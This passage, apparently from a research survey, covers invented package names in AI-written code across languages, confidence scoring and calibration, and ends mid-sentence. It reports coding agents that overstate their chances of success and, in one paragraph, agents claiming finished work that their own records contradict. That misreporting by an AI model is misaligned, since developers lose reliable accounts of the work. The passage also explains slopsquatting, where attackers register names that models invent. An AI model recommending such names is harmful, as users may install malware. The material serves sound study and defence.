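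This comparison is rougher than it looks. Churilov's figure for the best 2024 model, 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, covers only Python. All five newer models did worse than that in Python but better than GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00% in JavaScript. The two studies also collected package names differently. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, read install commands but not import statements. They found the other packages by asking the model what its code needed and what might help with the task.

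The difference in method may help explain why the results for the two languages reversed. In 2024, all 14 models tested in both languages invented more packages in JavaScript. In 2026, all five invented more in Python. Churilov suggests that Python's package names follow more varied conventions, which gives a model more ways to guess wrong. But JavaScript programs normally import a package by its registry name, so mismatched import names can inflate only the Python count. Removing the known mismatches didn't eliminate the gap, though the unknown ones are still in the data.

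### Rust and Ruby

Djire and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in four languages. For each language, they had GPT-4o-mini turn the description of each of the 1,000 most popular packages into a task. The models replied with a list of packages, which the researchers checked against a copy of the registry from March 2026. In a second test, each prompt told the model to install and use a package that doesn't exist. These are the rates per mention, averaged across the eight models.

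| Language | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a fake package |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 73.3% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 76.2% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 86.3% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 57.1% |

Rust had the highest rate of invented packages on ordinary prompts but the lowest on prompts that included a fake package. This is again partly because the rate depends on how many packages a model lists. When prompts included a fake package, Mistral-7B invented 1,361 names in Rust and 992 in JavaScript, but its rate was lower in Rust (46.6% against 65.7%) because it listed nearly twice as many packages there.

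Zheng and colleagues studied only Rust, using 2,794 tasks from Stack Overflow, GitHub projects and package descriptions. They describe a study of 14 models, but their main result comes from six. Of the 48,494 package references in those six models' code, 22.23% named packages that do not exist. The rate ranged from 16.18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.90% for Claude 4 Opus. Churilov measured lower rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Python (5.64%) and JavaScript (2.74%).

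The Rust figure is probably much too high. Zheng and colleagues found that 45.47% of the "invented" packages were real parts of Rust's standard library, which they believe the models mistook for packages. Without them, the rate is about 12%. The models may not have made a mistake in all of these cases. The researchers identified packages partly by looking for names followed by two colons, but Rust's standard library types can appear in the same form. A correct program can declare `use std::collections::HashMap;` and then call `HashMap::new()`. A parser that processed only the call could count `HashMap` as a package, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe any check for earlier declarations.

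Their examples of near misses raise the same suspicion. They report that, excluding standard-library modules, about a third of the invented names match a real package except for a missing hyphen. Several of the examples look like Rust types written in lower case, and another looks like a type a programmer might define for an exercise.

Parsing errors would also explain why the rate barely changed with model size. It was 20.41% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (0.5 billion parameters) and 20.07% for the largest (32 billion). Zheng and colleagues suggest that all the versions were trained on too little Rust for size to help. Djire and colleagues, who had no code to parse, found that size made a large difference in Rust. The rate fell from 39.9% to 18.5% between two sizes of Gemma 3, and from 63.1% to 33.7% between two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

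Djire and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which the rate of invented packages varied with the size of the model, the programming language and how specific the prompt was.

### Whether rarity explains the differences

Zheng and colleagues attribute Rust's problems to scarce training data. They note that The Stack, an earlier public collection of code, holds about 40 GB of Rust, 190 GB of Python and 480 GB of JavaScript. This explanation fits the ordering of Rust and Python on ordinary prompts. However, Djire and colleagues found almost the same rate in Python and JavaScript, even though JavaScript has more than twice as much code. Rust is also far less rare than Julia or Fortran.

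The size of the registry offers another explanation. npm holds about 4.2 million names, so a guess may match a real package by accident and escape the count. Spracklen and colleagues' data give some idea of how often this happens. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 8.7% existed in npm, but only 0.2% existed in Rust's registry. They interpret the npm matches as models confusing Python with JavaScript, which probably accounts for some of them. Even if all of them were accidents, hiding 8.7% of the guesses would lower a true rate of 38% only to about 35%, well above the 23% that Djire and colleagues measured in JavaScript. (Guesses made for JavaScript might match npm names more often than these Python guesses did.)

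Djire and colleagues think that Rust's strict naming conventions make models less likely to invent packages, and that Ruby's smaller collection of packages gives models less information to work from. They offer this to explain the results with fake packages, but it fits poorly with Rust's last place on ordinary prompts. They also took the fake names from Python and JavaScript and checked only that those two registries lacked them, so a few may be real packages in Rust or Ruby.

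Within a single language, the rate of invented names depends on the prompts. Across Churilov's five models, the rate was higher for tasks written from package descriptions than for Stack Overflow questions. For both kinds of prompt, it was also higher in the set based on what was popular in 2023 than in an older set, at 5.44% of mentions against 4.79% for written tasks and 3.10% against 2.28% for Stack Overflow questions. All five models came out long after 2023, so the topics were probably not new to them. The models may have seen less material about these topics, which would be a small effect of rarity within a language.

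Rarity is still a reasonable explanation for part of the gap between Rust and Python, but these studies weren't designed to test it. Their written tasks come mostly from popular packages. A better test would be to write tasks in the same way for popular and obscure packages from one registry, then compare the rates. R would be a good choice of rare language because it has a central registry, CRAN.

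### When somebody registers the name

Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malicious code. A developer who follows the assistant's advice then installs it. Nesbitt (2025) recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the attack's name, "slopsquatting", came out of a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025. Before the attack had this name, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison (2024) describes in *1st April 2024*.

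The attack works best with names that models invent repeatedly. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. This is weak evidence that the model was confident in those names if the researchers used the same temperature as in their main runs, where they asked for package lists at 0.01. At that temperature, a model gives its top choice almost every time, even when that choice is only slightly more probable than the next.

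Different models also invent some of the same names. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 of them in Python. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of every model in the study.

In April 2025 there were no confirmed attacks of this kind, according to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). Churilov later found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, though its publisher may not have got the name from a model. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

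Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for most of that time. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 others, so publication had no visible effect. With so few published names, however, the study could have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

An invented package name in Rust code doesn't install anything by itself. Rust's build tool, Cargo, downloads only the packages declared in the project's `Cargo.toml` file, and the build fails if the code refers to an undeclared package. In Python, too, importing a missing package causes an error, and only an install command downloads code. The danger is that the programmer, or an agent working alone, may respond to the error by installing the missing package. If an attacker has published a package under that name, the attacker's code can run in Rust even before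 the program does, because Cargo runs a package's build script during compilation.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to look up each package before installing it. This would catch nearly all of Churilov's invented names, since about 99% were still unregistered after six months. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that a package passes this check once an attacker has registered its name, and that the attacker can also add convincing documentation. This is the case that matters most for security. Accepting only well-known packages is safer but would also reject nimbusdrop and most other rare libraries.

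In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combine the registry check with a classifier that judges a package by its name and registry details. Across 300 prompts, their system produced code without invented packages in 76% of runs. The rate of invented packages ranged from 0% to 10% on routine tasks and from 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke them.

*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names as the model writes them. A model that can't write an unregistered name may still recommend a real package that has nothing to do with the task. In Djire and colleagues' tests, only about 15% of the recommended packages were among the ten whose descriptions best matched the task.

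Other remedies are meant to keep the model from inventing packages. Retrieval searches a collection of package descriptions and adds the best matches to the prompt. In self-correction, the model reviews the packages it named and tries again if it rejects any. Results differed across the three studies that tested both methods. The table gives rates per mention.

| Study | Models and language | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-correction |
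|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Python | 16.1% | 12.2% | 13.0% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B, Python | 26.3% | 13.4% | 25.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, Rust | 21.9% | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OpenCoder, Rust | 19.3% | 18.3% | 17.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, Rust | 20.1% | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Djire and colleagues | Eight models, Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% |
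| Djire and colleagues | Eight models, JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% |
| Djire and colleagues | Eight models, Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 31.9% |
| Djire and colleagues | Eight models, Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 33.4% |

In Rust, retrieval cut the rate of invented packages by about two-thirds in Djire and colleagues' study and hardly at all in Zheng and colleagues'. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Djire and colleagues asked only for a list of packages, so a model could do well by copying the retrieved names. They had also written the tasks from registry descriptions, which made the right package easy to retrieve. Zheng and colleagues had the models write code, and if many of the "inventions" they counted were parsing errors, no remedy could have removed them.

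Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or its settings but don't identify one. A team that adds retrieval for a rare language should therefore measure its effect in that language and not assume that a gain in Python will carry over.

Retraining gave the largest improvement in the 2024 study, but it also made the model much worse at coding. Spracklen and colleagues trained DeepSeek Coder on 560,000 answers from their main runs, after filtering out the invented packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, while the share of HumanEval problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

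Self-correction depends on whether a model can detect package names it has made up. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own answers, so they could often detect invented names they had given without warning. CodeLlama classified most of the names as valid, and self-correction barely improved its results.

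## Obtaining a confidence score for generated code

A registry lookup can expose an invented package but doesn't check whether the rest of the code works, so a tester needs a confidence score for the whole answer. The table lists the main ways to get this score.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Probabilities of the tokens the model wrote | None |
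| Entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives at each position | None |
| Agreement among sampled programs | Ordinary use of the model and a way to run code | About ten more programs |
| Agreement among different models | Ordinary use of two or more models and a way to run code | About ten more programs |
| Model as judge | Ordinary use of a model | One more request |
| Probe | The model's internal activations and labelled examples | Almost none once trained |
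| Stated confidence | Ordinary use of the model | A few more tokens or one more request |

Some of these scores, such as entropy, aren't probabilities, so they can't be calibrated until recalibration converts them into probabilities. Most studies therefore report AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the generated code.

### Average token probability

The simplest score is the mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens it wrote:

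(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.

A rare language can distort the mean token probability without affecting whether the code is correct. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, tends to keep common words whole and cut unfamiliar ones into fragments. Suppose a model gives a function name a probability of 0.40. If the name is a single token, it enters the mean as 0.40. If it is four fragments, the first may have a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.99 each, because the first largely determines the rest. The average for the name is then 0.84, although the model's uncertainty about which function to call is the same. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.39, which is close to the original 0.40, but a product also shrinks as a program gets longer.

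A token's probability can also be low when the code is correct, because there may be several valid ways to write it. R accepts both `x <- 5` and `x = 5`, so a model that splits its probability evenly between them gives the operator it writes a probability of about 0.5, even though either is correct. This happens in common languages too, but a model that has seen little of a language may split its probability more evenly between valid alternatives.

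*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 23 confidence scores on four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Seventeen scores used the generated code, and six used only how the model processed the prompt. The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain short Python tasks with stricter tests than HumanEval and MBPP. For each model and problem set, the best score that used the code had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. Most of the prompt-only scores had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62.

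The best confidence score also differed between models. On HumanEval+, a measure of how strongly the code depends on the prompt reached 0.681 for Qwen2.5-Coder but only 0.506 for CodeLlama and 0.503 for OpenCoder. A tester who must choose one score in advance would therefore usually get worse results than the best figures.

Average token probability hardly differed between correct and incorrect programs. On MBPP+, OpenCoder's passing programs averaged 0.924 and its failing ones 0.922. Only 71% of its programs passed, so the average would be overconfident as a probability of correctness. It would also barely help anyone find the failures.

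On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use 139 libraries, CodeLlama gave its failing programs a higher average probability (0.956) than its passing ones (0.943), and so did Qwen2.5-Coder. For both models, every program in the top 10% by average probability failed. If models generally behave this way with library code, average probability is useless for rare libraries. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 8.2% of the tasks, while *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.7% for the 3-billion-parameter version on 155 BigCodeBench tasks. A formatting or grading fault may have caused many of the larger model's failures, and some of its high-probability programs that were marked as failing may have been good code.

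Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the average probability of OpenCoder's failing programs on MBPP+ from 0.869 to 0.922. The average for passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the AUROC barely changed (0.523 before, 0.509 after). DeepSeek-Coder's AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565. Before tuning, its failing programs had tended to score higher than its passing ones. A team that flags code below a fixed confidence should therefore recheck its threshold whenever the model changes.

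### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability at one position. It is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If a model gives `put`, `send`, `store` and `upload` a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one name 0.95 and another 0.05, the entropy is only 0.20, even when the favoured name is wrong. Entropy can thus reveal doubt about a rare library, but it can't reveal a confident habit carried over from a familiar one.

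*Code Is More Than Text* proposes averaging only the five highest token entropies in a program, so that hundreds of certain tokens don't outweigh a few uncertain ones. Across four sets of Python problems, this method had an average AUROC of 0.728 for Qwen3-14B, 0.673 for Devstral Small and 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.657, 0.547 and 0.483.

These figures look better than those of Rathnasuriya and Yang, but much of the difference comes from the choice of problems. On MBPP, the five-token score reached only 0.57 to 0.62 for these three models, no better than the older scores reached on MBPP+. Its highest results were about 0.80, for Qwen3-14B on programming-contest problems. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on HumanEval, it reached only 0.466, which is worse than guessing.

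The study also tested Qwen3-Coder-30B on HumanEval problems in four other languages. The last row of the table shows the better of two versions of a method that compares the text of several sampled programs.

| Score | C++ | Java | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.543 | 0.624 | 0.510 | 0.582 |
| Highest single entropy | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Average of five highest | 0.648 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.625 |
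| Similarity of sampled programs | 0.581 | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.597 |

The five-token score worked about as well in these languages as in Python, but all four have plenty of public code. In a rare language, harmless choices, such as between `<-` and `=`, could take up all five places and leave the one doubtful function name out of the average.

On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, the five-token entropy method took 2.3 seconds per problem, while comparing sampled programs took 7.1 seconds. Entropy in the comments alone had an AUROC of 0.375, so models were more often right when their comments had higher entropy. But leaving comments out made the score slightly worse.

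### Agreement among sampled programs

If a model solves the same task several times and the programs all behave alike, the answer may be more reliable. The tester samples perhaps 12 programs at a temperature above zero, runs them on the same inputs and groups those that produce identical outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the correct outputs. If p(s) is the share of programs in group *s*, the disagreement is

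H = −Σₛ p(s) ln p(s).

Semantic entropy is 0 when all twelve programs fall into one group and 0.56 when they split into groups of nine and three. Programs that do the same thing go in the same group, even if one assigns values with `<-` and another with `=`.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with the entropy of the program text on LiveCodeBench. Semantic entropy correlated with correctness at between −0.60 and −0.74 for seven models, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation for text entropy ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, so for some models, code with higher text entropy tended to be more correct.

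The main weakness of using agreement between samples as a confidence score is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Wei and colleagues sampled six programs for each easy problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. In 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, five or six programs gave the same wrong outputs. This could be worse in a rare language if the model carries over conventions from a common one. For example, Lua counts list positions from 1 and Python from 0, so a model might write 12 Lua programs that all start at the wrong position and give the same output.

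Crashes can also be mistaken for agreement. Wei and colleagues considered only programs with valid syntax, but a Lua program that calls an invented function has valid syntax and fails only when it runs. If 12 programs call 12 different invented functions, and the software treats a crash as another output, it puts all 12 in one group with an entropy of zero. The tester should count crashes as failures rather than as a shared answer.

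Without a compiler or interpreter, programs can't be grouped by behaviour, and the substitutes are weaker. Rathnasuriya and Yang's three measures of textual similarity had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63. Wei and colleagues tried grouping programs by code similarity, by text embeddings and by symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths. None of these worked as well as running the code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested a method that compares the model's internal states across samples. Its AUROC was 0.53 for Qwen3-Coder-30B in Python, C++ and Java, which is close to guessing.

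Another substitute is to compare plans. *Code Is More Than Text* has the model write ten plans in ordinary language, each with six to ten steps and no code, and measures how similar they are. This works for any programming language and had an average AUROC of 0.716 for Devstral Small. But "upload the report" is the same step whether the library's function is named `put` or `upload_file`, so the plans can be similar even when every program the model writes calls a function that doesn't exist.

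The same study also asks the model to write ten tests for its own program and counts how many the program passes. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a combination of entropy, plans and tests reached an AUROC of 0.748. Removing the tests lowered it to 0.617, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than 0.01. The tests were therefore the most useful part, but they require running code. The researchers left them out of their C++, Java, Go and JavaScript experiment because a uniform sandbox for four languages was too complex to build, although they still needed results from those languages' official tests to know which programs were right. Running generated tests is likely to be harder in a rare language whose only interpreter is poorly maintained.

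Where an interpreter exists, the model could avoid writing tests in the rare language by using tests that compare only printed text, as in Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' benchmark. It could still get the expected outputs wrong.

### Agreement among different models

Wei and colleagues reasoned that different models tend to make different mistakes. When they took three programs from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with a large group of identical wrong programs fell to 6%.

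To calculate the score, they average the group shares over the *L* models,

p̄(s) = (p₁(s) + … + p_L(s)) ÷ L,

and take the entropy of the result. This equals the average disagreement within each model plus the disagreement between them. Suppose one model always produces behaviour A and another always produces behaviour B. Each has an entropy of zero on its own, but together they have an entropy of 0.69, so the score shows that at least one model is wrong.

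With 12 programs per problem, combining Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the score's correlation with correctness from −0.674 to −0.740. Adding Qwen3-Coder-30B to gpt-oss-20B strengthened it from −0.596 to −0.712. Pairs of models from the same family gained less, and adding gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B made no difference. Some of the gain may come from the change in the set of programs, because Wei and colleagues compared each mixed score with the correctness of the mixed set rather than the set that one model wrote.

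The benefit was clearer when the score was used to decide which answers to accept. With the threshold set to let through 5% of wrong answers, Qwen3-8B's own semantic entropy let through 40% of the right ones, and the combination with GLM4-9B let through 72%.

Different models may make the same mistakes more often in rare languages, since they probably learned from much the same public code. Models from competing companies can even generate the same nonexistent package names, as Churilov found. A second model helps only if it has information the first lacks, for example because its developers trained it on the rare language or gave it the library's documentation.

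### A second model as judge

A judge, which can be another model or the same model in a new request, reads the task and the code and estimates whether the code is correct. If the tester can see token probabilities, the probability of "Yes" is a finer-grained score than the yes-or-no answer.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's external judge had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. Campos and colleagues did better with two newer open models that judged their own programs. On LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, the probability of "Yes" had an average AUROC of 0.759 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.696 for gpt-oss-20b. The table gives the results by language for one of their three splits of the problems. Its accuracy figures weight right and wrong programs equally, so guessing would score 50%.

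| Model | Language | Programs that passed | Programs accepted | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Python | 41.7% | 44.1% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | C++ | 24.0% | 32.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Java | 37.5% | 31.2% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Python | 76.8% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | C++ | 68.4% | 35.1% | 57.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Java | 59.8% | 38.6% | 65.4% |

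Qwen3-Coder accepted too many of its programs in C++ and too few in Java, so the direction of the error can differ even between common languages. gpt-oss rejected most of its programs in all three languages, although most of them passed. It normally reasons before answering, but here it had to answer immediately. Letting it reason for about 1,100 tokens raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 on a smaller sample.

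Much of a judge's success comes from recognizing hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem, Qwen3-Coder gave the correct one a higher "Yes" probability only about 63% of the time. A judge may therefore be better at identifying which tasks need checking than at choosing between two answers.

A judge that was not trained on nimbusdrop cannot directly detect that `upload_file` is wrong. The familiar name may even lead the judge to rate the code higher. The judge could check the name if given the library's documentation, but the developer has to find that documentation first.

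### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from these numbers. In its simplest form, it calculates

σ(w · h + b),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled programs, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a related approach, which contrasts the hidden states for right and wrong solutions to the same task.

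Probes do well on tasks that resemble their training data. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench and weaker results on other kinds of task. A probe can also work before the model writes any code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, using Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Long prompts tend to describe harder tasks, but removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered the AUROC only to 0.842.

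Such a probe must be detecting mostly the difficulty of the task, since the model hasn't written any code yet. It might detect that a request is hard, but it can't determine whether the model will write `put` or `upload_file`.

Campos and colleagues trained a probe on programs in one of three languages (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in one of the other two. The AUROCs below are averages over the languages.

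| Model | Score | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Contrast of right and wrong programs | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Contrast of right and wrong programs | 0.760 | 0.666 |

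Changing the language removed most of the probe's advantage for Qwen3-Coder and all of it for gpt-oss. The contrast method still worked well for Qwen3-Coder but not for gpt-oss. The probability of "Yes" hardly changed for either model, because it had not been fitted to programs in the first language. All three languages tested were well known, so a probe trained on Python could do worse in Julia or Fortran.

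A tester could instead train a probe on the rare language itself. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) fits a separate probe for each combination of model, language, type of security flaw and prediction target. Getting enough labelled programs is difficult. Campos and colleagues used 512 correct programs and 512 incorrect ones. If a model solves 5% of tasks in a rare language, a tester would need to generate and run about 10,000 programs to collect 512 correct ones. The tester also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out closed models.

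### Acting on a weak score

Rakasi and colleagues tested whether a score that takes little compute could improve code by triggering retries. They used three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters and a probe trained to predict whether sampled programs would disagree. If the predicted uncertainty was too high, the model generated a new program, up to five times.

On HumanEval, this lowered the share of solved problems for all three models, but the test had only 31 problems and the losses were one, one and three. On 155 BigCodeBench tasks, two models got worse by 3 to 4 percentage points and the third improved by 6. The new attempts were random samples, which sometimes replaced a correct first answer.

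A second procedure ran the tests and tried again until the program passed. It improved every result by 6 to 26 percentage points. An improvement was almost guaranteed, because the same tests were used to decide when to stop and to grade the answers. A developer who had a complete set of tests wouldn't need a confidence score.

The study also reports a correlation of up to 0.84 between correctness and a score called P(True), far stronger than for its other scores. P(True) usually means the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Here it means the share of sampled programs that passed the benchmark's tests, so it measures accuracy directly rather than the model's confidence.

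### Stated confidence

People who use closed models through a chat window or an editor usually can't get token probabilities or activations. They can still sample several programs or ask a second model, but the easiest option is to ask the assistant how sure it is, either when it writes the code or in a separate request. Rakasi and colleagues showed each model the problem and its program and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. The scores correlated weakly with correctness (0.33, 0.09 and 0.11 in absolute value), and less strongly than average entropy did (0.42, 0.23 and 0.22).

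Those models were very small, but larger ones also overstate their confidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on whether their code was secure, with 2,000 answers per model at each of six temperatures. It compared stated confidence with token probabilities and two consistency-based methods. All three models were overconfident, and changing the temperature helped little. A review rule that approved code with a score of 0.8 or more would therefore have approved insecure programs.

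Stated confidence avoids some of the problems that token probabilities have in rare languages, because fragmented names and alternative spellings don't affect it directly. It also doesn't require a compiler. But the model has to recognize that a language or library is unfamiliar before it can lower the confidence it states. If it treats nimbusdrop as an ordinary storage library, it may state the same confidence as for boto3.

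### Refusal and "I don't know"

Whether a model answers or refuses can serve as a confidence score with two values. In principle, a prompt can set the confidence above which the model should answer by stating a scoring rule. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses 19 and "I don't know" scores zero, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 95%, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

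Rathnasuriya and Yang tried a prompt of this kind, telling the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, with a high penalty for mistakes and no penalty for "I don't know". For an MBPP+ task that required checking whether a number could be written as the difference of two squares, OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for the sum of two squares. The researchers say the other models also tended to write code when they should have declined, but they give only this example and no refusal rates, so it's unclear how often the prompt worked.

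A tester should report how many questions the assistant answered as well as how many answers were right. If it answers 40 of 100 questions about a rare library and gets 30 right, its accuracy on the questions it answered is 75%, but it has solved only 30% of the tasks. Checking which questions it declined is also useful, because a refusal can come from a safety rule or an unclear request. Frequent refusals don't necessarily mean that a model is careful with the questions it does answer, as GPT-5.4-mini's results in Churilov's study show.

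### Coding agents that predict their own success

An agent can inspect a project before it gives a confidence estimate, which should give it an advantage over a model that answers immediately. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files in real software projects. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read files but not run code. It gave one estimate before the work began and another after seeing the finished change. In a third version, it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

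| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The average estimates were all far too high. Newer models may do better, but the models tested were among the best available at the time. The estimates also discriminated poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. The earlier estimate discriminated slightly better for all three models, though 100 tasks were too few to establish the difference.

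Seeing the code can make an agent overlook its doubts about an unfamiliar name, as happened in one task involving a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent put the chance of success at 45%, because the exact name of a Chromium option would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a plausible change, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

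Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. It improved discrimination for Gemini and Claude, though not conclusively. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures by almost the same amount, which recalibration could have done more cheaply.

The researchers also asked for estimates during the tasks. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The drop was almost as large on tasks that failed as on tasks that succeeded, so a developer who stopped the agent when its confidence fell would also have stopped runs that were going to succeed.

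Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A coding agent's final report can be unreliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found that the coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. A developer who asks only for a summary would miss the contradiction.

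Kaddour and colleagues don't break down their results by programming language, so their study can't show whether agents lower their estimates in languages they handle badly. The esoteric-language problems that Sharma and colleagues gave to six agents would be a good test of this, because most of the agents did far better in some of the languages than in others. Researchers could ask each agent for an estimate before every problem and check whether its estimates are lower in the languages where it solves fewer problems.

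## Scoring calibration separately for each language

A tester can measure calibration with a confidence score and a test result for every answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 ways to do this. One diagram and four numbers are enough to compare languages, but each misses something.

A made-up example shows why each language needs its own results. An assistant attempts 1,000 tasks and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.80.

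| | Tasks | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 900 | 747 | 83% | −3 points |
| Rare language | 100 | 53 | 53% | +27 points |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 points |

The pooled result looks perfect because 900 answers with 3 points too little confidence cancel out 100 answers with 27 points too much.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

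A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester sorts the *n* answers by confidence into *M* bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Bin *m* holds n(m) answers, conf(m) is their average confidence, and acc(m) is the share of them that are right. Each bin becomes a point, with conf(m) on the horizontal axis and acc(m) on the vertical axis. If the assistant is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence.

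Lane advises against plotting a bin at its midpoint, because that is misleading when most of the bin's scores lie near one end. Lane also adds error bars to show how uncertain each point is. In the example, the pooled diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. In separate diagrams, Python's point would be slightly above the diagonal and the rare language's point would be far below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

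ECE = Σₘ [n(m) ÷ n] × |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

ECE is 0 for the pooled answers, 0.03 for Python and 0.27 for the rare language. Because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it doesn't show whether the assistant was overconfident or underconfident.

ECE also doesn't measure usefulness, since a score that always equals the average success rate has an ECE of almost zero. When Spiess and colleagues rescaled the confidence scores of three models, the average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, partly because rescaling had moved the least informative scores into one bin around the average success rate. They call this "bucket collapse".

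### The Brier score and the Brier skill score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

B = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the confidence score of answer *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. At a confidence of 0.80, each right answer contributes (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.80² = 0.64. The two languages therefore score

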